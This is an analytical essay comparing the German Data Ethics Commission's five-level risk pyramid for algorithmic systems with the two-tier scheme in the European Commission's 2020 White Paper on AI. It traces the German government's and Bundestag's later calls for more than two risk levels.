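# The influence of Germany's Data Ethics Commission on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

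## What the Data Ethics Commission proposed

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a body of sixteen experts that advised the German federal government on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2019 it published its report, the Opinion, which proposed that the European Union regulate software on a five-level scale according to how much harm it could do. On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which cited the German proposal but divided AI applications into only two groups. The White Paper was an early step towards the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024.

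### Mandate and standing

The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it one year to develop ethical benchmarks, guidelines and specific recommendations for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity. Its members included lawyers, ethicists, computer scientists, data protection commissioners, the heads of the national industry and consumer federations, and an adviser at the European Commission. According to an account in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a German magazine on computing and society, they met every month for at least two days. The deadline was a strain because members from different disciplines used the same words for different things and had little time to sort this out.

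The government had asked the Data Ethics Commission questions under three headings: algorithm-based decision-making, AI, and data. The Data Ethics Commission regrouped them under two, data and algorithmic systems. It considered AI only one variant of an algorithmic system, raising much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. It used "algorithmic system" to mean software that makes or supports decisions, together with the setting in which people use it. A simple scoring formula without machine learning can qualify.

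The Data Ethics Commission handed over its Opinion on 23 October 2019, about fifteen months after the government founded the group, according to Ulrich Kelber's 2019 lecture *Alle meine Daten*. Kelber was the federal data protection commissioner and a member of the group. The Opinion had 240 pages and 75 recommendations, as Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* noted. It was meant to guide the government but was not binding. Germany could not enact the central proposal, a new EU law, alone because, with few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU laws.

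A white paper comes before such a draft. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal portal, defines European Commission white papers as documents that propose EU action in a specific area. They are meant to open a debate with the public, interested parties, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and reach a political consensus. The European Commission then takes the comments into account when it drafts legislation, according to EU Monitor's *White paper*, a reference page on EU procedure. Parliament and Council can amend that draft before they adopt it. A white paper therefore creates no duties, but it determines which options people debate.

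### How to judge criticality

In Recommendation 36, the Data Ethics Commission set out the principle behind its whole scheme, a "risk-adapted" approach in which requirements become stricter and official intervention goes further as a system's potential for harm grows. It called a system's level of potential harm its criticality.

Criticality depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The Data Ethics Commission judged severity by the importance of the rights at stake (such as privacy, life and physical integrity, and freedom from discrimination), the damage to each person (including damage that is hard to express in money), and the number of people affected. It also considered harm to society as a whole, which it thought could go well beyond the sum of individual harms. Likelihood depends, among other things, on how complex the decision is, whether anyone can reverse its effects,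 and what part the software plays in making it.

The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three degrees of algorithmic involvement in decisions. A decision is "algorithm-based" if a human makes it with the help of calculated information, "algorithm-driven" if the output narrows the human's real room for choice, and "algorithm-determined" if consequences follow automatically, with no human decision in the individual case. The commission did not treat human involvement as a safeguard in itself. In recommendation 52, it argued that systems that only inform or steer a human may in practice have almost as much influence as fully automatic ones, and it wanted protection to cover both.

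Recommendation 36 also calls for assessing the whole "sociotechnical" system. This covers the people involved and every phase from development, including the training data, to use in a particular environment and later corrections. The assessment also considers who operates the system, because harm may be more likely or more severe when the operator is the state or a company with great market power. The same program could therefore be placed at a higher level in a public authority than in a small shop.

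### The five levels

The Data Ethics Commission drew its scheme as a pyramid, with harmless applications at the broad base and banned ones at the narrow tip. In between, each level adds measures to those that apply at the level below.

| Level | Potential for harm | Regulatory measures | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | None beyond the general quality requirements for any product | 39 |
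| 2 | Some | For example transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies, checks after the fact, access rights for people affected | 40 |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use | 41 |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter oversight and transparency, up to publication of the factors, their weightings, the data and the decision model, and a live interface through which authorities can watch the system continuously | 41 |
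| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | 42 |

Other recommendations tie further duties to the same levels. Operators would have to label systems from Level 2 upwards, so that people know when and to what extent an algorithm is being used (no. 45). This duty would apply at every level if someone might mistake a machine for a human in an ethically troubling way. The risk assessment that starts at Level 2 would cover self-determination, bodily integrity, property and discrimination as well as data protection, and would include error rates for particular groups of people where these matter (no. 49). For Level 4 systems used by the state, the Data Ethics Commission wanted lawmakers to consider a right to information that anyone could exercise without giving a reason (no. 48).

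The Data Ethics Commission recommended some measures more firmly than others. It wrote that regulation "can and should" begin at Level 2 where there is a need for it, and that untenable applications should be banned. It wrote only that approval procedures at Level 3 "may be justified". Much of the middle of the pyramid is therefore a set of options for a legislature rather than fixed obligations.

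The Opinion's example for Level 1 is the algorithm in a drinks vending machine. Its example for Level 2 is dynamic pricing in online retail, where a shop changes its prices with supply and demand but does not tailor them to individual customers. The Data Ethics Commission judged the potential for harm there to be mostly low, but above the threshold of relevance because such pricing can conceal discrimination. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, criticised both examples in its detailed reply, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020). It asked whether, if a vending machine marks the safe zone, everything more "dangerous" than a vending machine will need official control. It also thought it excessive to derive a need for regulation from ordinary supply-and-demand pricing.

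The complaint has some merit for Level 2, where an online shop without personalised prices could have to publish a risk assessment. It is weaker for Level 1. The Data Ethics Commission used the vending machine as an example of a system to which no special rules apply, yet Bitkom wrote that even washing machines and vending machines would come to need regulation under the scheme.

In its executive summary, the Data Ethics Commission put no named application at Levels 3, 4 or 5, but some of its recommendations suggest where the stricter measures would apply. It regarded the use of algorithmic systems by public authorities as particularly sensitive in general and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment there (no. 68). For online platforms that act as gatekeepers to democratic debate by selecting and ranking news, it suggested examining measures up to and including advance licensing (no.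 65), the Level 3 instrument. It would allow algorithmic systems only peripheral tasks in lawmaking and the courts (no. 69), which comes close to a partial ban. The Data Ethics Commission did not assign levels to these cases, so the match is inferred from the measures.

Bitkom found the classes hard to separate, especially Levels 3 and 4, where an official would have to tell "significant" harm from "serious" harm, and considered the descriptions unusable in practice. It also asked who would classify systems, and what would happen when developers adapt an algorithm for a new purpose or combine it with others. The Data Ethics Commission had left much of this open on purpose. In recommendation 37 it left the legislator to work out a test with definite criteria, uniform for all systems, and in recommendation 39 it called the five levels "a useful first stage". The European Commission could therefore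 take over the five-level structure, but the thresholds between the levels had yet to be defined.

Bitkom also objected that the scheme seemed to consider only the abstract potential for harm and to ignore its probability. This is an understandable misreading. Likelihood is half of the test for criticality, but it appears in the explanatory text, while the numbered recommendations on the five levels refer only to "potential for harm".

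### What the proposal asked of the EU

In Recommendation 43, the Data Ethics Commission proposed putting its measures into a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR, or EUVAS in German). An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to put it into effect. The proposed regulation would set horizontal rules, which apply across all sectors, on which systems are admissible and how to design them, transparency, the rights of people affected, technical and organisational safeguards, and the structure of supervision. Sectoral rules at EU and national level would then add detail for particular fields, again guided by the systems' criticality.

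The proposal therefore had two levels, the second of which was partly national. Supervision would also remain largely national. The Data Ethics Commission wanted to give the tasks primarily to the authorities that already oversee each sector (no. 55), and to create a national centre of competence to support them with technical and regulatory expertise (no. 56). It thought the EU's Product Liability Directive, which dates from the 1980s, would very likely need amending (no. 75). It also wanted a more flexible, risk-adapted regime to replace the approach in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which starts from a prohibition of certain automated decisions (no. 52).

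In recommendation 44, the Data Ethics Commission argued that a new regulation was needed alongside the GDPR because algorithmic systems can harm people without processing any personal data, and the harm may be to their property, bodies or equal treatment rather than their privacy. It expected the new rules to need more flexibility than data protection law offers, and it asked the drafters to define the boundary between the two.

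The Data Ethics Commission gave more general reasons for acting at European level. In a closing chapter on "a European path", it argued that Germany and Europe face competitors with very different values and models of society, and that European technology should stand out for its consistent alignment with European fundamental rights. It warned that a country that depends too heavily on others becomes a "rule taker", whose citizens live under requirements set by foreign powers or by private corporations with little democratic legitimacy. The executive summary contains no argument that differing national rules on algorithms would split the EU's single market, although that is a common reason for choosing a regulation.

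Bitkom opposed the horizontal design. It insisted that regulators assess risk vertically, field by field, and asked where existing law falls short. It pointed out that the GDPR already protects all the rights and freedoms of the people whose data a company processes, not only their privacy. Bitkom fairly asked for evidence of harm from systems that use no personal data before lawmakers went further, and did not find enough of it in the Opinion. The experts answered on principle that regulation is necessary and that ethical principles cannot replace it, especially where fundamental rights are at stake.

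### What would count as influence

The clearest trace the Opinion could have left in the White Paper is a citation. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the proposal and thought it worth naming, but not that they changed anything because of it, since officials also cite work they have decided not to follow. It also does not show how much of the work they had read. An English executive summary had been available since October 2019. IIC (2020), a notice from the International Institute of Communications, reported the full English translation on 3 March 2020, two weeks after the White Paper, though the translation may be older than the notice. German speakers in Brussels could read the original from the start.

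Influence in a stronger sense would mean that the European Commission adopted a feature of the Data Ethics Commission's design. The idea of matching duties to risk was already circulating widely by 2019. Bitkom pointed to Canada's algorithmic impact assessment and the EU's own ethics guidelines as other attempts to evaluate such systems, and to the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. If the White Paper set stricter rules for riskier applications, it could have drawn them from any of these. It would be better evidence of influence if the White Paper included more distinctive features, such as the five steps, the extension beyond AI to algorithmic systems in general, or the live interface for supervisors.

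The Opinion could also have had an indirect influence, by changing what others demanded. A government or an association might compare the White Paper with the Opinion's five levels and ask the European Commission for something closer to them. Such requests would not change the White Paper, but they could still affect the law, because comments on a white paper feed into the drafting of legislation. Even opponents of the scheme could make similar demands. Bitkom rejected the five levels but outlined a graded model with three, under which a law would permit harmless uses, prohibit critical ones, and allow those in between if there were adequate safeguards. It did so on 2 April 2020, six weeks after the White Paper appeared, so its proposal could affect only the later legislation.

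## What the White Paper took from the report and what it left out

### The citation on page 10

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mentions the Data Ethics Commission once, in a sentence on page 10. It states that the German body had called for five risk-based levels of regulation, from no rules for the most harmless AI systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. The sentence has no footnote and omits the title and date of the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion. A drafter could have written it from the pyramid diagram in the Opinion's executive summary alone. It refers to AI systems, whereas the Opinion covers all algorithmic systems, and to a complete ban, whereas the Opinion recommended a complete or partial one.

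The European Commission mentioned the German proposal in a paragraph about the single market. It noted that member states were pointing to the lack of a common European framework, and gave the proposal as an example, along with the prototype of a Danish "data ethics seal" and a voluntary Maltese certification system for AI. It concluded that without an EU-wide approach there was "a real risk of fragmentation in the internal market".

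The German example fits this conclusion badly. Denmark and Malta had national schemes. According to *Denmark*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, the Danish government worked on its seal with a consortium. Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Malta Towards Ethical and Trustworthy AI* (2019) announced what it called the world's first national AI certification programme, to start in October 2019. But the Opinion was only advice, and it called for an EU regulation, so it is weak evidence that Germany was about to set up its own scheme. It does support the paragraph's opening claim, since a German body had asked for common rules, but the European Commission left out that part of the proposal.

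On page 15 the European Commission repeated the argument without naming any country. It wrote that several member states were exploring national legislation, "as indicated earlier", although none of the three examples on page 10 was a plan for a national AI law. The argument mattered because the EU can harmonise national rules where differences between them obstruct the internal market. Anyone proposing an EU law on AI therefore needed signs that such differences existed or were coming, and the Opinion was one such sign.

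The White Paper does not mention the Data Ethics Commission on pages 16 to 18, where it sets out the design of the new rules. There the European Commission justified a risk-based approach by proportionality, saying the rules should work without placing an excessive burden on companies, especially small ones. If the European Commission had wanted to present the German scheme as a model, this was the place to name that scheme, or to explain why two tiers would work better than the German five.

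### The two-tier scheme

The White Paper set out options for consultation, so most of its scheme is written in the conditional. The scheme starts from products and services that rely on AI. The European Commission proposed two criteria for deciding whether an application is high-risk, and an application would have to meet both.

The first criterion is the sector. The law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors where significant risks are expected, and the legislator would review it periodically. The examples given are healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. The second criterion is the particular use, because many uses in a risky sector are harmless. A use could meet this criterion if it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person or company, if it could cause injury, death or significant damage (material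 or immaterial), or if those affected cannot reasonably avoid its effects.

The European Commission named two groups of uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. The first was recruitment and other situations that affect workers' rights. The second was remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and other intrusive surveillance. The European Commission added that it could consider further applications that affect consumer rights.

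High-risk applications would face six kinds of requirement:

- **Training data** broad enough to cover the relevant situations and representative enough to avoid prohibited discrimination.
- **Records** of the data sets, the programming and the training methods, which authorities could inspect on request.
- **Information** about what the system is for, its limits and its expected accuracy, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine.
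- **Robustness and accuracy**, including reproducible results and resistance to attacks.
- **Human oversight**, which could mean that a person approves a decision beforehand (the refusal of social security benefits, for example), reviews it afterwards (the refusal of a credit card) or can switch the system off.
- **Special requirements** for particular applications, above all remote biometric identification.

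Before such an application reached the market, it would have to pass a conformity assessment. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, including checks of the algorithms and the training data. Systems that continue to learn in use might need repeated assessments. A system that failed because of its data would have to be fixed, for instance by retraining it in the EU. The European Commission suggested that "notified bodies", testing organisations designated by the member states, could carry out the assessments.

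All other AI applications would stay under existing law. Their providers could volunteer to meet the same requirements, or a similar set, and receive a quality label. The requirements would be binding once a provider chose the label.

### The schemes side by side

| Feature | Opinion | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | Two |
| Object | All algorithmic systems, including simple formulas | Products and services that rely on AI |
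| Test | Likelihood and severity of harm, for the whole sociotechnical system | Risky sector and risky use, with exceptions |
| Role of sectors | Sectoral laws add detail to horizontal rules | The sector decides whether most applications can be high-risk at all |
| Who classifies | The legislator writes a uniform test; who applies it is open | The legislator lists the sectors; who judges the use is open |
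| Check before use | Approval may be justified from Level 3 | Conformity assessment for high-risk applications |
| Lower risks | Labelling and a published risk assessment from Level 2 | Existing law and a voluntary label |
| Continuous supervision | Live interface possible at Level 4 | Market surveillance, with records on request |
| Bans | Complete or partial at Level 5 | No banned category |

The White Paper merges Levels 1 and 2 into its lower tier and Levels 3 and 4 into its upper tier, and leaves out Level 5. This correspondence is only approximate because the White Paper also considers a system's sector. A system with serious potential for harm could fall into the lower tier if its sector is not on the list of high-risk sectors and no exception applies.

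In *Risikoregulierung der KI*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology response to the consultation, Orwat, Folberth and colleagues (2020) considered this preselection of sectors inappropriate. They pointed to algorithmic discrimination on internet platforms, including a dispute over job advertisements that Facebook showed differently to men and women. Such a company would probably belong to the media sector, which the European Commission had not listed. If a preselection was needed at all, they preferred to base it on how much people depend on what is at stake, such as work, housing or credit. This criterion is closer to the Opinion, in which the severity of harm depends on the rights affected.

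The White Paper's scope is narrower than the Opinion's, but the difference is smaller than their terms suggest. The European Commission referred to a definition of AI by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of outside advisers. That definition includes systems built on symbolic rules as well as systems that learn from data, but it still requires software that interprets data and decides how to reach a complex goal. It would probably exclude a fixed points formula for ranking applicants, which the Opinion would cover.

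Neither document settles who decides a system's risk level. The European Commission wanted a test that everyone concerned could easily apply, which suggests that companies would mostly classify themselves. Gasparotti and Harta analysed an earlier draft in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020), written for the German think tank Centre for European Policy. They warned that companies would have a reason to play down the risks of their products unless the law defined high risk precisely. The five-level scheme would have this problem at four thresholds instead of one.

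The White Paper had no general category for AI systems too harmful to allow, but it left open a ban on one technology, remote biometric identification in public places. The European Commission announced a European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify such identification. It also noted that existing data protection law already prohibits, in principle, the use of biometric data to identify people, with narrow exceptions.

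The duties in the two documents overlap much more than the structures do. The Data Ethics Commission wanted clearer rules for documenting data sets and models, and an obligation on operators of sensitive applications to log program runs that may cause lasting harm (no. 50). It also wanted minimum technical quality (no. 51) and, for Levels 3 and 4, licensing or preliminary checks by supervisors (no. 54). The White Paper's requirements include a counterpart to each of these. The duties differ mainly in the levels of risk they cover. The Opinion's labelling duty could apply even at Level 1, while the European Commission listed its version among the requirements for high-risk applications.

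### Three cases

Applying both schemes to the same systems shows how much these differences matter. The levels given for the Opinion are inferred from its criteria.

The White Paper gives the example of software that schedules hospital appointments. Healthcare meets the sector criterion, but the European Commission judged that a flaw in such a system would normally not be serious enough to justify legislation, so the scheduler stays in the lower tier. Under the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion, a program that only fills free slots would belong at Level 1 or at most Level 2, since staff can easily correct a wrong booking. If it also ranked patients by urgency, an error could delay treatment, and the program would move to a higher level. This version could also meet the White Paper's second criterion, because its use would carry a risk of injury. The two schemes therefore give similar results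 for this case, except that Level 2 could involve a published risk assessment.

The report and the White Paper differ most on personalised pricing in an online shop. The Data Ethics Commission put dynamic pricing at Level 2 even without personalisation. Setting prices by customer profile carries a greater risk of discrimination and is harder for customers to notice, so Level 3 is plausible, particularly for a retailer with great market power, and the shop could then need approval before using the system. The White Paper does not include retail among its example sectors or pricing among its exceptions. Unless the legislator added an exception for consumer rights, the shop would only have to follow existing consumer, equality and data protection law. If the shop used a fixed rule to raise prices for owners of expensive phones, the new framework might not even classify the software as AI.

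The two schemes again treat recruitment software similarly, but for different reasons. The White Paper classes it as high-risk in every sector because of its importance for individuals and because the EU already has law on equality in employment, so all the requirements and the conformity assessment would apply. Under the Opinion, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of undoing a lost job opportunity point to Level 3, or to Level 4 for a system that many large employers use. The Data Ethics Commission would also have wanted protection where the software only advises a recruiter, and the White Paper's phrase "for recruitment processes" is broad enough to cover such software.

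The White Paper came closest to the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion where it made exceptions to its own sector criterion. It cites existing EU law as the reason for the recruitment exception, so the similarity is not necessarily a sign of German influence.

### Where the shared features could have come from

Comparing the texts can show which features of the Opinion are missing from the White Paper and which document came first, but not what officials discussed. For example, a conversation with the European Commission adviser who sat on the Data Ethics Commission would not be recorded in the White Paper. The comparison also cannot show whether officials considered the five levels and rejected them or simply ignored them. Features that the texts share may come from a common source, and there is a good candidate for most of them.

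The High-Level Expert Group is another possible source of the White Paper's requirements. The European Commission stated that it had taken the group's guidelines of April 2019 into account when it drew up the six kinds of requirement. The guidelines set out seven principles, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. More than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019. Their feedback indicated that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight, and all three became part of the proposed requirements. Because the guidelines appeared six months before the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion and contain much the same standards for algorithmic systems, the similarity between the Opinion and the White Paper's requirements is weak evidence of the Opinion's influence.

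The credit to the group also calls for some caution. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two of its members, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the European Commission had developed the White Paper without the group's direct input and that they had learned of its contents from the press. They also found the division into high and low risk too coarse. The European Commission evidently drew on the group's published work without consulting its members on the draft, and it could have used the Opinion in the same way. But it credited the group, not the Data Ethics Commission, for the content of the rules.

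Orwat and colleagues listed the High-Level Expert Group, the Data Ethics Commission and the Council of Europe as bodies that had proposed grading rules by risk. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran wrote in *The Regulation of AI* that the High-Level Expert Group had warned against uniform rules for low-risk AI, which is close to the reasoning behind the White Paper's lower tier. In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, a commentary for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published the same day as the White Paper, Kayser-Bril described the sorting of systems by risk as "in line with" the German proposals. That is a fair description of the principle, but Kayser-Bril did not claim that the German proposals had influenced the White Paper.

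Some of the White Paper's wording seems to come from existing law. "Legal or similarly significant effects", in the second criterion, closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions. For conformity assessment, the European Commission wanted to use the EU's established procedures for products wherever they existed. The Opinion's licensing at Level 3 has a similar purpose, but the White Paper's conformity assessment comes from product-safety law, which uses testing bodies and focuses on the moment a product enters the market.

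In July 2019, three months before the Opinion, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days as President of the European Commission. She took office on 1 December, as Hunton's *European Commission Publishes Plans for Regulation of AI* noted, and the White Paper, which fell short of the promised legislation, followed on day 80 by Kayser-Bril's count. Her pledge explains why the European Commission would have published something on AI rules in early 2020 even without the German report. The short deadline may also have favoured a simple scheme, since five levels would have needed four thresholds that nobody had yet defined.

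### The leaked drafts

According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft White Paper that leaked on 17 January 2020 dated from mid-December, less than two months after the Opinion. Gasparotti and Harta's detailed description of its options shows that it already included the two cumulative criteria as one way to define high risk. The first required a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport, police or the judiciary. The second required possible legal effects, injury, death or significant material damage. The basic choice of two tiers therefore predates the consultation on the White Paper and the German government's response to it.

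It is uncertain whether this draft already cited the Data Ethics Commission. Gasparotti and Harta did not mention a citation, but they were assessing regulatory options and had little reason to repeat a passing reference. A later draft leaked in the week before publication. Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for ‘high-risk’ AI* reported that the later draft warned of a "patchwork of rules" and gave Denmark and Malta as examples, without Germany. The European Commission may have added the sentence about Germany in the last few days, or the reporter may have picked two examples out of three. If the sentence was a late addition, the Opinion can hardly have been the starting point for the design, though officials could have read the Opinion long before they cited it.

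Revisions to the White Paper brought it closer to the Opinion in one respect and moved it away in others. The final text added immaterial damage to the second criterion, which brought it closer to the Data Ethics Commission's broad idea of harm. But the December draft had included an option of special duties for public authorities, with closer scrutiny for more important decisions, which Gasparotti and Harta compared to a Canadian directive. It had also discussed banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years, although the European Commission already preferred to rely on full implementation of the GDPR. Slaughter and May's *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation* noted that the European Commission was reluctant partly because a ban might hamper the technology's development.

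The parts of the draft that most resembled the German proposal were special duties for the state and the possibility of a ban. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* reports that the version of 21 January contained neither. The published White Paper brought back parts of the public sector only as a possible entry on the list of risky sectors, and it did not restore the possibility of a ban.

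## The German government's call for more than two risk levels

The German federal government answered the White Paper in a 28-page statement that broadly supports the European Commission but asks for more than two levels of risk. The statement is undated, but it draws lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic, so the government probably finished it in spring 2020 at the earliest. It was public by 1 July, when Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) described it, drawing on the news website Euractiv.

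That same week, Germany took over the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. The Center for Data Innovation's *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea* (2020), a critical think-tank commentary, expected this to give the German view more weight with the European Commission. The presidency ended in December, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so Germany could use it to press its ideas while officials were drafting the law, but did not chair the negotiations on the text.

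### Two arguments against the two-tier scheme

The German government agreed that the EU should regulate AI according to risk, because this keeps intervention proportionate, and that any necessary rules should apply throughout the EU. It generally welcomed the White Paper's six kinds of requirement and supported a compulsory conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Its main objection concerned the systems that were not classed as high-risk. It thought a classification with more than two levels was appropriate, and asked the European Commission to develop one with the member states.

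The government based its argument for more levels on the White Paper. The European Commission had conceded that neither horizontal nor sectoral law covers certain aspects of AI, yet under the two-tier scheme only existing law applies to systems below high risk. The government therefore called it "questionable" whether existing law is enough for these systems.

This inference is reasonable, since a gap in the law does not close when the risk falls from high to moderate. The European Commission could reply that a gap justifies new duties only where the likely harm outweighs the cost of preventing it. To counter that reply, the government would have needed an example, but it named no application below high risk whose harm existing law fails to address. Its argument is a good reason to look for such applications, but it does not show that a middle level is needed.

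The government also objected to the requirement that both the sector and the use be risky, because it excludes some risky uses from the start. It agreed that the European Commission's exceptions, such as recruitment, deserve special attention, but concluded that a definition that needs such exceptions should be reconsidered and, if necessary, widened.

This objection is stronger, but it does not support adding a third level. If the EU dropped the sector test, more applications would count as high-risk, but there would still be two tiers. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2020), made the two points separately in its comments of 18 June. It wanted legal requirements for dangerous applications in any sector, such as insurance or online retail, and it also criticised the scheme as "binary" and asked for graded levels. Widening the top tier even weakens the case for a middle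 one, because fewer harmful systems would remain outside the top tier.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that it makes no sense to examine dating apps as strictly as credit scoring. A graded scheme would avoid this by setting lighter duties for dating apps. The think tank argued more convincingly that consumer law already covers low-risk systems and that additional rules would raise companies' costs. The government could not show that the benefits would justify these costs because it had not said which duties the middle levels would involve.

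### The proposed classification

The German government proposed classifying systems by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. It listed the interests at risk as life and health, property, democratic processes, the environment, the climate, and participation in social and economic life. It proposed no specific control for applications without potential for harm ("ohne Schädigungspotenzial") and requirements that match the risk for the other classes.

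The government also wanted the people applying the law to be able to assign a system to a class in practice. This is hard to achieve, as Bitkom's complaint about telling the Opinion's Levels 3 and 4 apart had shown. The government wanted the classification to take account of the public interest and individual benefit without hampering innovation. It did not explain whether a large benefit could move a dangerous system into a lower class.

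For high-risk systems, the government suggested a register and a duty to report accidents and other incidents, neither of which is among the White Paper's six kinds of requirement. It argued that these duties would disproportionately burden the police and other security authorities, because they use almost exclusively high-risk systems. It therefore proposed that one central body should keep the register for all these authorities, and said that the same body could also certify their systems.

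The government was much more cautious about bans. It mentioned them in brackets, next to energy efficiency, as examples of further requirements that the EU should consider. It noted that whether to allow remote biometric identification at all was still being debated, and asked for clear legal requirements before anyone uses it. It also saw a gap in the European Commission's reliance on data protection law, which restricts the use of these systems but not their sale, so it wanted the EU to examine graded rules for selling systems that consumers could run on their own phones.

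The government returned to the subject twice in its comments on product safety, in firmer language. It called a graded approach with workable risk classes "necessary" (p. 24) and a differentiated classification an "essential precondition" for effective approval and control (p. 28). It gave no number of levels in either place.

### How close the response comes to the Opinion

| Point | Opinion | Government's response |
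|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | More than two, number left open |
| Measure | Likelihood and severity of harm | Likelihood and size of harm, with benefits also considered |
| Harmless systems | No special rules | No specific control |
| Middle levels | For example labelling and a published risk assessment, with approval possible from Level 3 | Requirements that match the risk, not specified |
| Most dangerous systems | Complete or partial ban | Bans to be examined |
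| Object | All algorithmic systems | AI, in a definition that covers as many applications as possible |
| Legal form | A new EU regulation | Changes to existing law, and new AI rules if a review finds them necessary |
| Supervision | Mainly existing national authorities | Existing national authorities, and new ones where there are none |

The response implies at least three levels: harmless systems, systems with relevant risk, and high-risk systems. Banned applications would make a fourth. The Data Ethics Commission had already drawn up a five-level scheme for the government, but the government left the number open, which was consistent with its request to work out the classification jointly with the other member states.

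The German government did not name the Data Ethics Commission in its response. It cited two EU expert groups, the High-Level Expert Group when discussing the definition of AI and another group when discussing liability. On page 28, it wrote only that the discussion of how to govern AI could include proposals from "further experts". The similarities between the response and the Opinion are evidence of the Opinion's influence, but the government did not acknowledge that influence.

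This evidence is fairly good. The government had received the Opinion eight months before the response became public, so officials working on AI regulation very probably knew the five-level scheme. The two documents match most closely at the bottom of the scale, where both exempt systems with no potential for harm from special rules. Their shared use of likelihood and severity is weaker evidence, because combining the two is a common way of measuring risk.

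Officials could also have reached the same view without the Opinion. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, of the High-Level Expert Group, had likewise found two categories too coarse. vzbv made a similar demand, but its view was less independent because its head had been a member of the Data Ethics Commission. The Opinion probably contributed to the government's position, but the response does not show how much.

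### Where the government held back

The Data Ethics Commission had called for a new EU regulation. The German government wanted the EU to review existing law first, and wrote that special rules for AI would "possibly" be needed, depending on the result. It also asked for relief for small companies and exceptions for research. It wanted the EU to consider letting useful systems onto the market quickly in a crisis such as a pandemic, as long as the risks seemed manageable.

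The German government was most reluctant about liability, the question of who pays when a system causes damage. It accepted limited changes to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products. It wanted the directive to state that software can be a product even when it is not part of a physical object. This agrees with the Data Ethics Commission's view that the directive would very likely need amending.

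However, the government opposed harmonising the member states' own liability laws. The European Commission was considering strict liability for the operators of certain risky AI applications, who would have to pay for damage even if they were not at fault. The government replied that danger depends mainly on the kind of object, such as a car, and not on whether AI controls it. A special rule for AI could leave conventional and autonomous cars under different liability rules for decades. The government also wanted national legislators to keep deciding who must prove what in claims against operators.

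On liability, the German government rejected the European Commission's single-market argument for regulating AI. National liability laws already differ for traditional technologies, it wrote, and nobody had reported serious obstacles to innovation as a result. The government therefore supported common European requirements for AI systems, but not common rules on operators' liability. It wanted a finer classification of risks without giving the EU more power in every field that the classification might affect.

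### References to the Data Ethics Commission in other official papers

Four other German papers from 2020 and 2021 could have made the connection that the response left out. The earliest is the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a reply dated 9 April to questions from the Green group in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Greens asked how the government would bring together the many parallel recommendations on AI, including those from the White Paper and a Bundestag inquiry. The government replied that it was following the work of all relevant bodies. It mentioned the Data Ethics Commission only in a quotation about the inquiry's plans to evaluate other bodies' results, and did not comment on the White Paper's two tiers.

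The only explicit link to the Data Ethics Commission comes from parliament. On 8 September 2020, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD groups tabled a motion on the White Paper, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). They wanted a review of whether the "dual" risk system was sufficient, which would include the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag inquiry. They argued that risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and that the risk of a given application can vary with how people use it. The internet industry association eco, which warned against treating AI as a regulatory problem, reported that the Bundestag intended to pass the motion that week.

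The motion calls only for a review, whereas the government had already concluded in its response that two risk levels were too few. The call for a review appears among the motion's general findings. An introductory sentence asks the government to press for the points that follow, but the numbered demands at the end mention neither the Data Ethics Commission nor the number of levels. They call for a differentiated approach by sector and application, and for regulatory hurdles in principle no higher than those for other technologies.

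On liability, the Bundestag motion even adopts the distinction between high-risk and low-risk AI and supports strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. The coalition groups were therefore not committed to a graded scheme in every field. Their motion shows that leading German politicians saw the Opinion as relevant to the debate about two tiers. The motion appeared more than two months after the government's response, so it cannot show what the government had in mind when it wrote that response.

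In December 2020 the German government updated its national AI strategy (Bundesregierung, 2020). It listed the Opinion among developments in Germany. In the next paragraph, on developments in the EU, it mentioned its own response to the White Paper without connecting it to the Opinion. It also wrote that the European Commission had built the White Paper on the work of the High-Level Expert Group, although it had an obvious opportunity to claim some credit for its own experts.

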